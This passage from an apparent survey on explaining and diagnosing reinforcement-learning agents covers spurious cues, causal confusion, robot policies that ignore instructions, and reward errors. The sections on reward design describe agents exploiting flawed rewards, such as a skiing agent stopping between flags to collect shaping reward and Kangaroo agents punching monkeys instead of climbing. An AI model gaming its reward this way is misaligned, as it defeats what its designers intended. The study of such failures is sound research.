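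A linear controller received 100 useful numbers and, by default, 1,000 irrelevant ones. The gap between its training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. The network's design also mattered. In a memorisation test, the agents received only the output of $g_\theta$, which gives them no rule that would carry over to new levels. On one simple control problem, the smallest of three image networks could memorise 30 levels but not 50, the next could memorise 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorise even 2. The three networks rank in the same order by how well they generalise on CoinRun, a platform game. The same cue can therefore be a serious risk for one design and a minor one for another, so it is worth repeating a diagnosis after changing the network.

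### Fixed and moving buttons

In a study of simulated bodies, Beylier and colleagues looked for a cue spread over a whole sensory channel. Their agent controls an arm with 26 muscles. A display shows a colour, and the agent has four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matches it. The agent receives camera images and information about its own joints and muscles (proprioception).

Agents trained on this task gave more of their measured attention to proprioception than to vision. One explanation is that the buttons never moved, so once the display had shown the colour, an agent could move its arm into a remembered posture without looking at the button. To test this, the researchers trained ten more agents on a version in which the button positions shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, these agents gave significantly more attention to the buttons than the ten with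 fixed buttons did ($p = 0.009$). Gradient maps showed an average difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.0, while those with fixed buttons scored 76.4. Each group played its own version of the task, so the scores show that moving buttons are much harder to learn, but not which group has the more robust policy.

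That comparison would require moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones. The paper reports no such test, so nobody knows whether these agents would press the empty place where a button used to be or correct their aim by sight. Beylier and colleagues say only that the reliance on proprioception "could be an instance of overfitting to redundant cues". Their result supports the narrower claim that changing a regularity in the environment changes how much the buttons influence the network. It is not evidence that looking at the buttons improves pressing, because the agents that looked at them most had hardly learned the task.

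The missing experiment would take little work because the agents already exist. The researchers could shift the buttons, leave the policies unchanged and count the correct presses. If the hand still goes to the old positions, that confirms that the agent relies on posture. Whether this is a fault depends on the agent's purpose, since an agent that models someone using a fixed control panel may be right to rely on posture.

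### Why seeing more can make a cloned policy worse

An expert's own actions can create a spurious cue. De Haan and colleagues describe a policy that brakes only when the dashboard's brake light is on, which happens in the demonstrations because the expert is braking. They compare this policy with one of the same design, trained on the same demonstrations with the dashboard masked. Both predict the expert's actions well, but only the second drives well.

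Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames in which the expert brakes ten times for ten frames each, and the brake light in each image shows whether the expert braked in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each braking episode and in the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, or 98 per cent accuracy. A policy that brakes when it detects a pedestrian may reach only 95 per cent, because pedestrians can be small or half hidden. Behavioural cloning therefore favours the rule based on the light. But the light predicts braking in the recording only because the expert's braking switches it on. When the policy drives, the car starts with the brake released and the light off, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

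Masking the dashboard makes the policy's predictions a little worse and its driving much better. More information does no harm in itself, but recordings alone are often not enough to determine which features caused the expert's actions and which resulted from them. De Haan and colleagues call confusing the two causal misidentification, and it is now widely known as causal confusion. Behavioural cloning learns $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of the expert's action $A$ given an observation $X$. To keep working when the situations it meets change, a policy needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of the action if somebody set the features of $X$ by hand. The two probabilities differ for the dashboard light, which comes on when the expert brakes but would not make the expert brake if somebody switched it on by hand.

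The experiments tested the idea on a car that has to climb a hill, a simulated hopping leg and three Atari games. In one condition, the observation included the previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the others but scored lower.

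The small number resembles the hint pixels, but it ruined the agents' play, while the hints had no visible effect. The hints showed the action the expert would take now, and presumably stayed correct while the agent played. The number showed the previous action, which during play was the agent's own, so an agent that copied it only repeated itself. Watching an agent play can therefore expose a planted cue that stops predicting the right action once the agent takes control, but can miss one that still predicts it.

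The cloned driving policy that received the car's recent path probably failed in the same way. De Haan and colleagues cite other driving projects in which such a history made the policy worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this failure the copycat problem. A saliency map of the latest camera image would not reveal the cue, because it lies in the difference between frames.

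De Haan and colleagues propose a repair that treats every feature as possibly spurious. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible sets of true causes, too many to train a policy for each. They instead train one network with randomly chosen features hidden, and include in its input which features are visible, so that it can act as the policy for any set. They then run it with different sets visible, record the reward, and estimate how much each feature helps or hurts. If an expert is available, they can ask for the right action in the situations where these policies disagree most. This needed far fewer answers from the expert than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the policy has reached.

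The method needs separate features to hide, but a camera supplies only pixels. Among later methods, *Fighting Copycat Agents* assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue and needs no interaction with the environment. OREO groups pixels into objects and hides whole objects at random. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to discourage reliance on irrelevant parts of the image, and reports that adding this technique to OREO improves the results. These methods try to prevent the fault, but they do not identify which cue a finished policy has learned.

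### Camera views and instructions in robot policies

Policies that take images and written instructions can also go wrong by ignoring the instructions, because the image alone may reveal the task. Xing and colleagues looked for the source of this problem in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory used its own room, cameras and tasks, with little overlap. When the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different laboratory's data.

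Their mathematical model divides the data into two halves that share neither tasks nor camera views. The normalised mutual information $\bar{I}$ measures how much the view reveals about the task, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here $C$ is the variety within the halves, the sum of the entropies of tasks and views in bits. If each half has one view and one task, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$. With four equally common views and four equally common tasks in each half, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I}$ falls to a third, but the view still determines which half a scene comes from. Variety makes this information a smaller share of the total, but only overlap removes it. A second formula in the paper gives an upper limit on $\bar{I}$ that falls to zero when both halves contain the same views and tasks in equal proportions. Consistent with this, when the researchers increased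 the number of camera views in a simulation from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own view, success on new combinations fell to zero.

They also ran a test with a real robot arm. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on recordings that paired camera view A with one object and instruction and view B with another. When they swapped the camera views, the robot often ignored the instruction and performed the task that had been paired with the view in training.

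| Training data for $\pi_0$ | Success on swapped pairs | Degree of shortcut use |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera view each | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus a third object recorded from both views | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other view | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Humans rated the degree of shortcut use by how far the robot carried out the wrong task. The third object helped even though it appeared in neither of the tested tasks, which suggests that it taught the policy to treat the camera view as irrelevant.

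The researchers found this cue by changing the robot's situation, without using an explanation method. They knew which change to make because they had built the correlation into the data. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot name the particular cues policies learn from the full collection, and they call for interpretability tools that could. A reliable map would be most useful for a dataset of that size, because nobody can list every pair of features in advance.

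Ordinary benchmarks can fail to reveal that a policy ignores its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy with the instructions masked and tested it on 24 household tasks. The masked policy succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 47.8 per cent for a policy that received the instructions. The result shows that the benchmark hardly requires language, but it doesn't prove that the policy given instructions ignores them, because two policies with similar scores may work differently.

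To find out whether a policy follows its instructions, researchers have to change the instruction in a familiar scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, that does this with tasks the robot could physically perform, and found that policies tend to carry on with the behaviour they learned for the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged the objects as well. The word "red" was a spurious cue because it went with a downward movement in the training data. When the red object was at the top, the policy GR00T-N1.6 still moved down. It followed instructions about position in 100 per cent of these rearranged scenes and instructions about colour in 5 per cent. Both papers based their findings on the policies' behaviour.

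### A policy that locates the object and reaches elsewhere

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined such tests with measurements inside the network. They tested six robot policies in simulation. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. In the other, they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object.

| Policy | Original tasks | Object moved | Different object requested |
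|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5% | 11.2% | 27.3% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |

The numbers are success rates. The rates for the original tasks include a group of longer tasks that the other columns omit, and most come from the policies' own developers, but these differences can hardly explain such large drops.

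Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed as well as the success rate, because the success rate does not show where the arm went. When they asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA moved the arm to the location for the scene's original task. The researchers call this a scene shortcut. The three $\pi$ policies usually moved the arm to where the newly requested object had stood in training, even though the object was now somewhere else. This is an instruction shortcut, because the instruction affects where the arm goes, but the policy uses a location remembered from training.

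After the objects were moved, $\pi_{0.5}$ first closed its gripper on the correct object in 62.6 per cent of episodes but completed the task in only 31.7 per cent. A shortcut to the object's old position cannot explain the many episodes in which the robot went to the correct object and still failed.

A robot that reaches for where an object used to be may have failed to find the object, or may have found it and still reached for the old place. To tell these apart, the researchers measured the transformer's attention weights from the words for an object to different parts of the image. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle rose from 0 to 30 per cent in $\pi_{0.5}$, but attention did not follow the bottle in $\pi_0$ or $\pi_0$-FAST. Yet $\pi_{0.5}$ usually reached for the old place, as the other two did, although someone who had only its attention map would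 have expected it to succeed.

The researchers next interrupted the flow of information inside $\pi_{0.5}$. The instruction can affect the action directly or through the image representation, which draws on the object's name. The researchers blocked each route in turn, in 200 episodes with moved objects, without changing the image or the words. They counted only episodes in which the gripper closed on the object and could not have reached it by another shortcut.

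| Condition | First closes on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 of 200 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy uses what it has located in the image, but that the direct route often overrides it. The rise to 64 is stronger evidence for this than the fall to 0. Blocking part of a network can easily damage it, so the fall might partly reflect general damage, but damage would rarely make a robot better at reaching a moved object. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. Training had done little to favour either route, because both led the robot to the same place.

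The attention weights again gave little sign of this. When the researchers blocked the direct route, the number of successful reaches more than doubled, but the attention from the action to the moved object changed little.

The repair depends on which of the two shortcuts the policy uses. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposed strengthening the instruction's influence by comparing the policy's predictions with and without it and amplifying the difference. This helps if the robot neglects the instruction, but it can make performance worse if the wording leads the robot to the object's old location. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the method reduced correct reaches for a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the wrong reaches ended at the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

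Their own repair adjusts the routes separately. The policy produces a movement by repeatedly following a predicted velocity $v$. Let $v_g$ be the change in $v$ due to the route through the image, and $v_d$ the change due to the direct route. The repaired policy uses

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d,$$

which amplifies the first and removes the second without any retraining. On one group of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, while success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The researchers chose the factor 5 using some of the same starting positions that they later tested, so the gain may be a little flattering.

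The repair did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce. The object's name drew hardly more on the sauce than on other objects, and $v_g$ did not reliably point towards it, so there was little useful information to amplify. The arm's movement alone did not reveal why it failed to reach the soup or the sauce. Measurements inside the network showed that the policy had located the soup but not the sauce.

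## Errors in the reward

When the reward is wrong, the unwanted behaviour earns reward even in situations where an agent following a spurious cue would stop earning it, and further training only makes the agent better at that behaviour. The second version of the fetching robot earns the most reward by going to the nearer blue box, and more varied rooms or a larger network would not change that. The engineers have to rewrite the reward, and an explanation helps if it gives them reason to examine it.

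A reward error can show up in an explanation in several ways. An object that matters to the designers may have no influence on the policy, or one they consider irrelevant may have a strong influence because it happens to bring reward. The value estimate may also rise for a reason nobody intended, for instance when the robot's arm comes close to the blue box.

All of these signs can have causes other than an error in the reward. An agent may ignore an important object because it has had too little training, or because another cue carries the same information, as the opponent's paddle did for the ball in Pong. An object may strongly influence the agent because it is a spurious cue, even when the reward is correct. The value estimate is a learned forecast and can be wrong. For example, if somebody puts a blue box on the left shelf, the first version of the robot may predict a reward for delivering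 it but receive none.

More generally, a policy explanation cannot prove a reward error because the finished policy does not contain the reward function used to train it. For the first version of the robot, the correct reward function and a faulty one that rewards whatever is on the left shelf give the same values throughout training. With the same starting weights and random choices, they produce identical networks, and therefore identical saliency maps and decision trees. To find out whether the reward function is wrong, the engineers have to read it, or run it on the unwanted and the intended behaviour and compare the totals. The explanation can suggest which behaviours to compare.

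### Ghosts in Ms Pacman

In Ms Pacman, the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase her. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that never reached human level at this game, and used blurring maps to investigate why. Several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors, which change appearance once their pellets are gone, as a proxy for the player's position. The maps highlighted neither the player nor the ghosts, and the agents failed to avoid the ghosts. The researchers therefore examined the reward and noticed that an agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it.

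The zero is less clearly a reward error. Being caught delays the agent and eventually ends the game, so the agent misses pellets it could have eaten. Suppose an agent eats one pellet worth 1 at every step, with a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$. Its future reward is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Losing the last life loses all 100, and a capture that only delays the agent by 50 steps loses about 39.5. For an agent that is good at finding pellets, avoiding ghosts therefore earns more than ignoring them under the written reward. For a beginner that eats few pellets, the difference is small and hard to learn from. This fits the researchers' view that the reward was too sparse for the agent to learn that being caught is bad.

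An obvious test would be to add a penalty for being caught, retrain the agents, and check whether they start to avoid ghosts and whether the ghosts become salient. Greydanus and colleagues do not report such a test.

They found similar maps in two other games. In Frostbite, the player leaps between platforms, but the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. In Enduro, a racing game, the map highlighted the distant mountains instead of the car the agent had to avoid. In all three games, the map of an agent that played badly left out an important object, but they traced this to a questionable reward only in Ms Pacman.

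### A second ball in Pong

In these examples the researchers had to work backwards from a puzzling map. Beylier and colleagues instead changed the reward deliberately and measured the effect on attention. They built three versions of Pong and trained agents on each with the A2C algorithm.

| Version | Reward from the first ball | Reward from the second ball | Ball with the most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
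| One ball | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing it | No second ball | First |
| Distractor | The same | None | First, with some attention left on the second |
| Two paying balls | The same | +1 for each hit with the paddle, −1 for missing it | Second |

Among 50 agents from each of the two-ball versions, final attention profiles were much more alike for agents trained on the same version than for agents trained on different versions. The separation between the groups was 0.97 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The reported $p$ of 0.01 is the smallest the test could produce, because it compared the real grouping with only 99 random ones. The other three saliency methods also linked each version's reward to the ball its agents attended to most.

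The researchers then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention. Distractor agents went for the worthless second ball in some trials, which matches the attention they continued to give it.

The two-ball results show why the same kind of profile can have different diagnoses. Suppose both balls affect the reward and the agent can hit only one. Hitting the second ball and missing the first brings $1 - 1 = 0$. Hitting the first and missing the second brings −1, followed by +1 only if the opponent fails to return the ball. If that happens with probability $p$, the expected total is $p - 1$, which is never more than 0. Counting only these points, choosing the second ball is consistent with the reward. The reward is misspecified if the designers wanted the agent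 to win at Pong, but nothing is wrong if they wanted it to keep the second ball in play, and the attention profile would be identical in both cases.

In the distractor version, hitting the second ball earns nothing, and missing the first ball to hit it costs a point, so the written reward ranks chasing the second ball below the intended behaviour. Beylier and colleagues present the agents' remaining interest in the second ball as an example of an unintended strategy arising from reward design, but it does not meet the test for a reward error. The agents may not have finished learning, or may have confused the two balls.

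The agents could plausibly confuse the two balls. One is white and the other yellow, but the software converts each frame to greyscale before the agent receives it. The usual conversion gives the balls very similar brightness values, about 236 and 226 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' choice, but this also shows less than it first seems to. The paper's appendix describes 20 new agents for each version, trained from the start with the colours exchanged. Their attention profiles showed the same pattern, so neither colour attracts attention by itself. However, a new agent can learn the new colours, so this control does not show that the agents ignore colour when they tell the balls apart. Showing that would require swapping the colours after training.

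The two versions differ in how the second ball moves as well as in the reward. The ball bounces off both paddles in the distractor version, but passes straight through the opponent's paddle in the version where it is worth points. The change in movement may explain some of the difference in attention. A cleaner experiment would change only the points.

### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive. She also earns points by punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. These agents included their SCoBots, which choose actions based on named objects and relations. They attribute this behaviour to the reward, saying that punching earns more in total than climbing to the joey.

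They fixed this by adding a reward for progress along the route. On each floor, the agent gains a point for every pixel it moves towards the next ladder and loses one for every pixel it moves back. It also gains a fifth of a point for every pixel it climbs. The table gives average scores over three training runs, with their spread.

| Player | Score | Completes the level |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 52 | – |
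| Image-based PPO | 790 ± 281 | No |
| SCoBot without guidance | 2,777 ± 1,332 | No |
| SCoBot with guidance | 4,050 ± 218 | Yes, in 100% of evaluations |
| Human | 3,035 | – |

The guided agents achieved the intended goal, but their score seems to conflict with the claim that punching earns more points. If the score is in the game's own points, as the comparison with humans implies, the agents that climbed also outscored the agents that punched. In that case, the original reward ranked climbing above what the unguided agents were doing, and they had failed to discover the better strategy. However, skilled punching may earn many more points than these agents managed. Image-based PPO agents scored 13,297 in an older version of the game software, and the paper does not report whether they climbed. To settle the question, someone would have to train one agent to punch as well as possible and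 another to climb, then compare their points.

Guided agents also differed from unguided ones in more than the added reward. Delfosse and colleagues removed several relations from the guided agents' inputs and withheld ten of the game's 18 actions, including every action that combines a punch with a movement. The agents could still punch without moving, but removing these actions may have made punching less attractive. Training agents with the added reward and the full set of actions would separate the effect of the reward from that of the missing actions.

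The form of an added reward can itself help with diagnosis. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a certain kind of addition never changes which policies are best. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score attached to a situation, such as how close the kangaroo is to her joey. The addition for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When the agent leaves a situation, it loses the added reward it gained on arriving, so the additions cancel over the whole game. Such additions can help an agent find the best policy sooner, but they cannot correct a reward that ranks the wrong policy first. If they stop the unwanted behaviour, the original reward was probably adequate and the agent had got stuck. The addition in Kangaroo comes close to this form, since the agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth. But the agent keeps what it gained from climbing when it loses a life, so the theorem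 does not apply exactly, and the original reward may have been wrong or the agent may have got stuck.

An added reward can also introduce a fault. In a skiing game, the agent has to pass between pairs of flags, but it receives the points for doing so only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distances to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, where it could keep collecting this reward. They then added a reward for downhill speed. With the final version, which rewards speed and changes in distance, the average score rose from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for humans.

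### Splitting the forecast of reward

A practical reward function is often a sum of several parts. Beylier and colleagues trained an agent to park a remote-controlled car using a simulated arm and a joystick. Early in training, most of the agent's reward came from moving the arm towards the joystick, and its attention to its own joints and muscles increased. Later, when more of the reward depended on parking the car, its attention shifted towards vision. These shifts show that the importance of the agent's inputs changed, but not which part of the reward it expected from a particular action.

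Reward decomposition provides that information. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a separate forecast for each part of the reward. If the reward is $R = \sum_c R_c$, the forecasts add up in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow R_c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $a^*$ is the action with the highest total forecast there. Every part has to use the same $a^*$. If each part's forecast instead used the action with the highest forecast for that part, the forecasts would describe different futures and their sum would not be the value of any single policy.

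The second version of the fetching robot is a small example. As before, the blue box is four steps away and the red box is ten, with a discount of 0.9. Suppose the blue box is to the left, the red box is to the right, and the engineers also subtract 0.02 from the reward for each step of movement.

| Part of the reward | Go left | Go right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the red box | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
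| Touching the blue box | 0.66 | 0 | +0.66 |
| Movement cost | −0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Total | 0.59 | 0.22 | +0.37 |

The robot goes left because of the blue box. Juozapaitis and colleagues also shorten such tables by keeping only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the combined disadvantages. Here the blue box is enough, because its advantage of 0.66 exceeds the total disadvantage of 0.35. An engineer who wanted the robot to go for the red box would immediately know which line of the reward function to check.

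The result depends on how the engineers divide the reward. If the program has a single part called "touching a box", that part's advantage for going left is $0.66 - 0.35 = 0.31$, and nothing looks wrong. The engineers have to think of separating the colours, much as they have to think of labelling the shelf before computing an attention profile.

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) uses a simpler method for a bot that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. The method simulates the next two seconds of play, adds up what each part of the reward contributes, and labels the largest contributor as the bot's current goal, such as "kill an enemy". It needs a model of the game but no separate forecasts, and it misses any reward that arrives after those two seconds.

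Another option is to divide the forecast by time. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) replace the single number with a list of the rewards expected at each of the next steps. They adapted existing Atari agents to produce such lists with little loss of performance. In Ms Pacman, a list could help explain why an agent walks into a ghost three steps away. If the list is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the agent has not learned that the ghost will stop it collecting pellets. If the list is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, it has learned this, and the engineers should check whether the alternatives bring even less reward.

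Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, forecast the situations themselves. While the agent learns, it also learns an outcome map $H(s,a)$, which records how often it expects to reach each later situation and action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives back the ordinary forecast:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a')$$

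They show that a trained agent's $Q$ alone is generally not enough to recover this map, since different futures can have the same total value. The agent has to learn the map during training. Storing an entry for every situation is feasible in a small world, but a camera image would need a much coarser description.

An outcome map is particularly useful for diagnosing reward errors because engineers can combine it with a different reward. With the movement cost left out, the map for going left has 0.66 at "touches the blue box", and the map for going right has 0.35 at "touches the red box". Going left is therefore worth 0.66 under the written reward, and going right is worth 0.35. The intended reward reduces the value of going left to 0 and leaves going right at 0.35, which reverses the ranking. This shows that the written reward favours the unwanted action.

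This calculation assumes that the forecast is accurate, so engineers should compare it with the rewards the agent then receives. The second version of the robot expects a reward for the blue box and gets it. In a room where the boxes have changed places, the first version may expect a reward for delivering a red box from the left shelf and get nothing. If the agent forecasts a reward for unwanted behaviour and receives it, the reward function does reward that behaviour. If the forecast repeatedly fails, the agent has learned something false about when it will be rewarded.

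### Rewards learned from people

Reading the reward function is only an option if somebody wrote it. For many tasks, designers find it easier to show people two recordings of an agent, ask which is better, and train a network to give the preferred recording a higher score than to write a reward function. The agent then learns from the network's scores. Nobody can simply read this network, and it can rely on spurious cues just as a policy can.

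*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) describes learned rewards that predicted preferences on held-out examples almost perfectly but produced poor policies. Irrelevant features that accompanied good behaviour, mistakes in the stated preferences and missing information made this problem worse. An agent that optimises such a reward tends to move into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low. Inspecting the learned reward is therefore necessary even when its error on held-out comparisons is low.

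Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods to the reward network itself in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They found that learned rewards often depend on accidental features of the environment, and that the saliency maps often responded to changes in the reward that did not matter. The second problem is specific to rewards, because two reward functions can give different numbers and still favour the same policy. Adding a term of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed could change every reward, and hence the map, without changing what the agent should do.

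In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use explanations to correct a learned reward before any agent acts on it. They start with pairs of recordings that someone has ranked. For a candidate reward $R$, the probability that recording $\tau_1$ ranks above $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}},$$

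where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along a recording and $\beta$ sets how reliable the rankings are. If $\beta = 1$ and the first recording earns 2 more than the second, the probability is about 0.88. The method looks for rewards that make the observed rankings likely, but many different rewards may do so equally well.

In a verification test, the program then explains the most probable reward in one situation from the recordings. The explanation gives the reward there and a number for each feature's influence on it. If the tester rejects the explanation, the program generates another from a different reward that also fits the rankings, and the tester picks the better of the two. The program updates its probabilities and repeats the tests until the tester approves every explanation.

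One example is a self-driving car whose recordings contain dogs only in the company of people. A reward learned from these recordings may favour stopping for people with dogs but not for a dog alone. A tester can discover this without staging the dangerous scene with a lone dog. When the tester asks about a person walking a dog, the explanation gives "dog" very little weight, and the tester can object to that.

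An explanation that omits the sign of a feature's influence can hide an error in the reward. Suppose one reward for driving on is $-3$ for a person plus $-1$ for a dog, and another is $-3$ for a person plus $+1$ for a dog. With both in the road, the totals are $-4$ and $-2$, so both rewards rank stopping above driving on. An unsigned saliency map shows 3 and 1 in both cases, but the second reward gives the car $+1$ for driving at a lone dog. A signed gradient distinguishes the two rewards. For a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features, Mahmud and colleagues prove that one perfect signed explanation identifies the reward, whereas an unsigned one can leave up to $2^d$ candidates.

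They tested the method in five small simulated worlds, each with a misleading pattern in its recordings. In WaterWorld, the water was always in the same places during training. DogWalk is the driving example. LavaLand's recordings contained no lava. In AVNav, a route-planning task, the roads with good mobile reception also had bad accident records. In CoinRush, coins and enemies always had fixed colours. The table gives the average true reward that agents earned in new scenes when the tester gave feedback by choosing between explanations.

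| World | Rankings only | With signed gradients | With unsigned maps | With the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Signed gradients gave close to the best possible result in four of the five worlds. In DogWalk, unsigned maps did much worse than no explanation, because they marked dogs as important without showing whether the reward for them was positive or negative. Unsigned maps worked as well as signed gradients where the only question was which feature mattered, as in WaterWorld.

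Accuracy stopped improving after 128 recordings with weighted-sum rewards and after 1,024 with neural-network rewards, because further recordings from the same source contained nothing about the missing situations.

Narrowing down the possible rewards takes more feedback in practice than the theory suggests. If the explanations were random, $\log_2(1/(1-x))$ choices would on average eliminate a share $x$ of the possible rewards, so seven choices would eliminate 99 per cent. But explanations of rewards that fit the same data are not random, and the experiments needed 64 choices for the weighted-sum rewards and 256 for the neural-network ones.

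The paper reports no human participants, and its proofs assume that the tester never makes a mistake. Its worlds are also described by short lists of meaningful features. LavaLand's list has an entry for lava, even though the value is always "no" in the recordings, so a gradient can show how the reward would change if the value were "yes". A reward network that receives camera images has no such entry, so a tester would first have to find out which pixels could mean lava.

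### Patching the policy instead of the reward

Rewriting a reward and retraining can take hours, and the new reward may have faults of its own. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi developed policy patches as a quicker repair. A patch replaces the policy in situations that a user describes and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

The user pauses the Mario game when the bot goes wrong and asks why it acted as it did, or why it didn't do something else. The answer gives the bot's goal, how safe the action is, and two relevant features of the situation. The user then edits this explanation, for example by changing "run right to make progress" to "jump right to kill an enemy" when an enemy is close.

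The program turns the edited explanation into a small training exercise. It creates situations with the chosen features, makes the bot begin with the suggested action, and rewards it only for the suggested goal. After the first few steps, the bot acts at random with a probability of 0.2, which rises by 0.05 after every failure, and otherwise follows its old policy. The exercise ends once the bot has reached the goal three times. The program then computes a new policy from this experience and copies it into every situation that matches the description. The process takes 5 to 30 seconds.

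Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning tried to repair a bot on a level designed to make it fail in three places. The bot ran into enemies when there were coins overhead, died when a platform cut its jump short, and jumped in circles near a trapped enemy. Twelve of the 13 got the bot to finish the level, and repairing the three faults took 25 minutes on average. Only eight could make every change they wanted, partly because the bot's description of the scene lacked the features they needed.

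For comparison, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight new bots with modified rewards, taking three to seven hours for each bot. Two still had all three faults, and the other six had only the first. The researchers conclude that the first fault probably came from an inaccurate model of how the game responds to actions, and the others from a misspecified reward.

The evidence for that diagnosis is weak. The bot had learned on the game's original first level, and the faults appeared in situations it had never encountered, so lack of experience could also explain them. A patch gives the bot both new experience and a new goal, so its success does not show which was missing. The researchers acknowledge that they need a better way to identify the causes.

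A patch also leaves the written reward unchanged, so any fault that came from the reward can return if the engineers later retrain the bot from scratch. Patches that cover similar situations but have conflicting goals can produce new unwanted behaviour. A local repair is also a poor way to change how the bot plays overall. A patch for the fetching robot could send its arm to the red box whenever both boxes are visible, but the robot would still collect its reward from the blue box in every situation the patch did not cover.

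## Failure in new scenes and pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent trained with a sound reward can still fail when its surroundings change, and its score alone doesn't show how. Under an orange lamp, the third version of the fetching robot loses track of the red box and gropes at the shelf. The first version competently delivers a blue box from the wrong place. Both receive zero reward, but the third needs training in more kinds of light, while the first needs training in scenes that separate the box from the shelf.

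### Missed and imagined objects in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges buzzsaws and moving enemies, and collects a coin at the right end. A program generates a new level each time. The coin is the only reward, so an agent's value estimate is roughly its predicted chance of finishing the level. Interpretability researchers examined one well-trained agent to find out why it still failed about 1 in 200 levels.

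They measured the influence of units in a middle layer instead of pixels. Let $A(x)$ be the activity of that layer for image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns this activity into the value estimate. The contribution of each unit is

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

This method, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient as the activity grows from zero to its actual level. It therefore registers an influence that has levelled off, which a plain gradient misses. The contributions add up to the value estimate minus $F(0)$, the estimate with all the units at zero. The researchers then grouped units that contribute together and named each group after the objects that activated it, such as "buzzsaw" or "coin".

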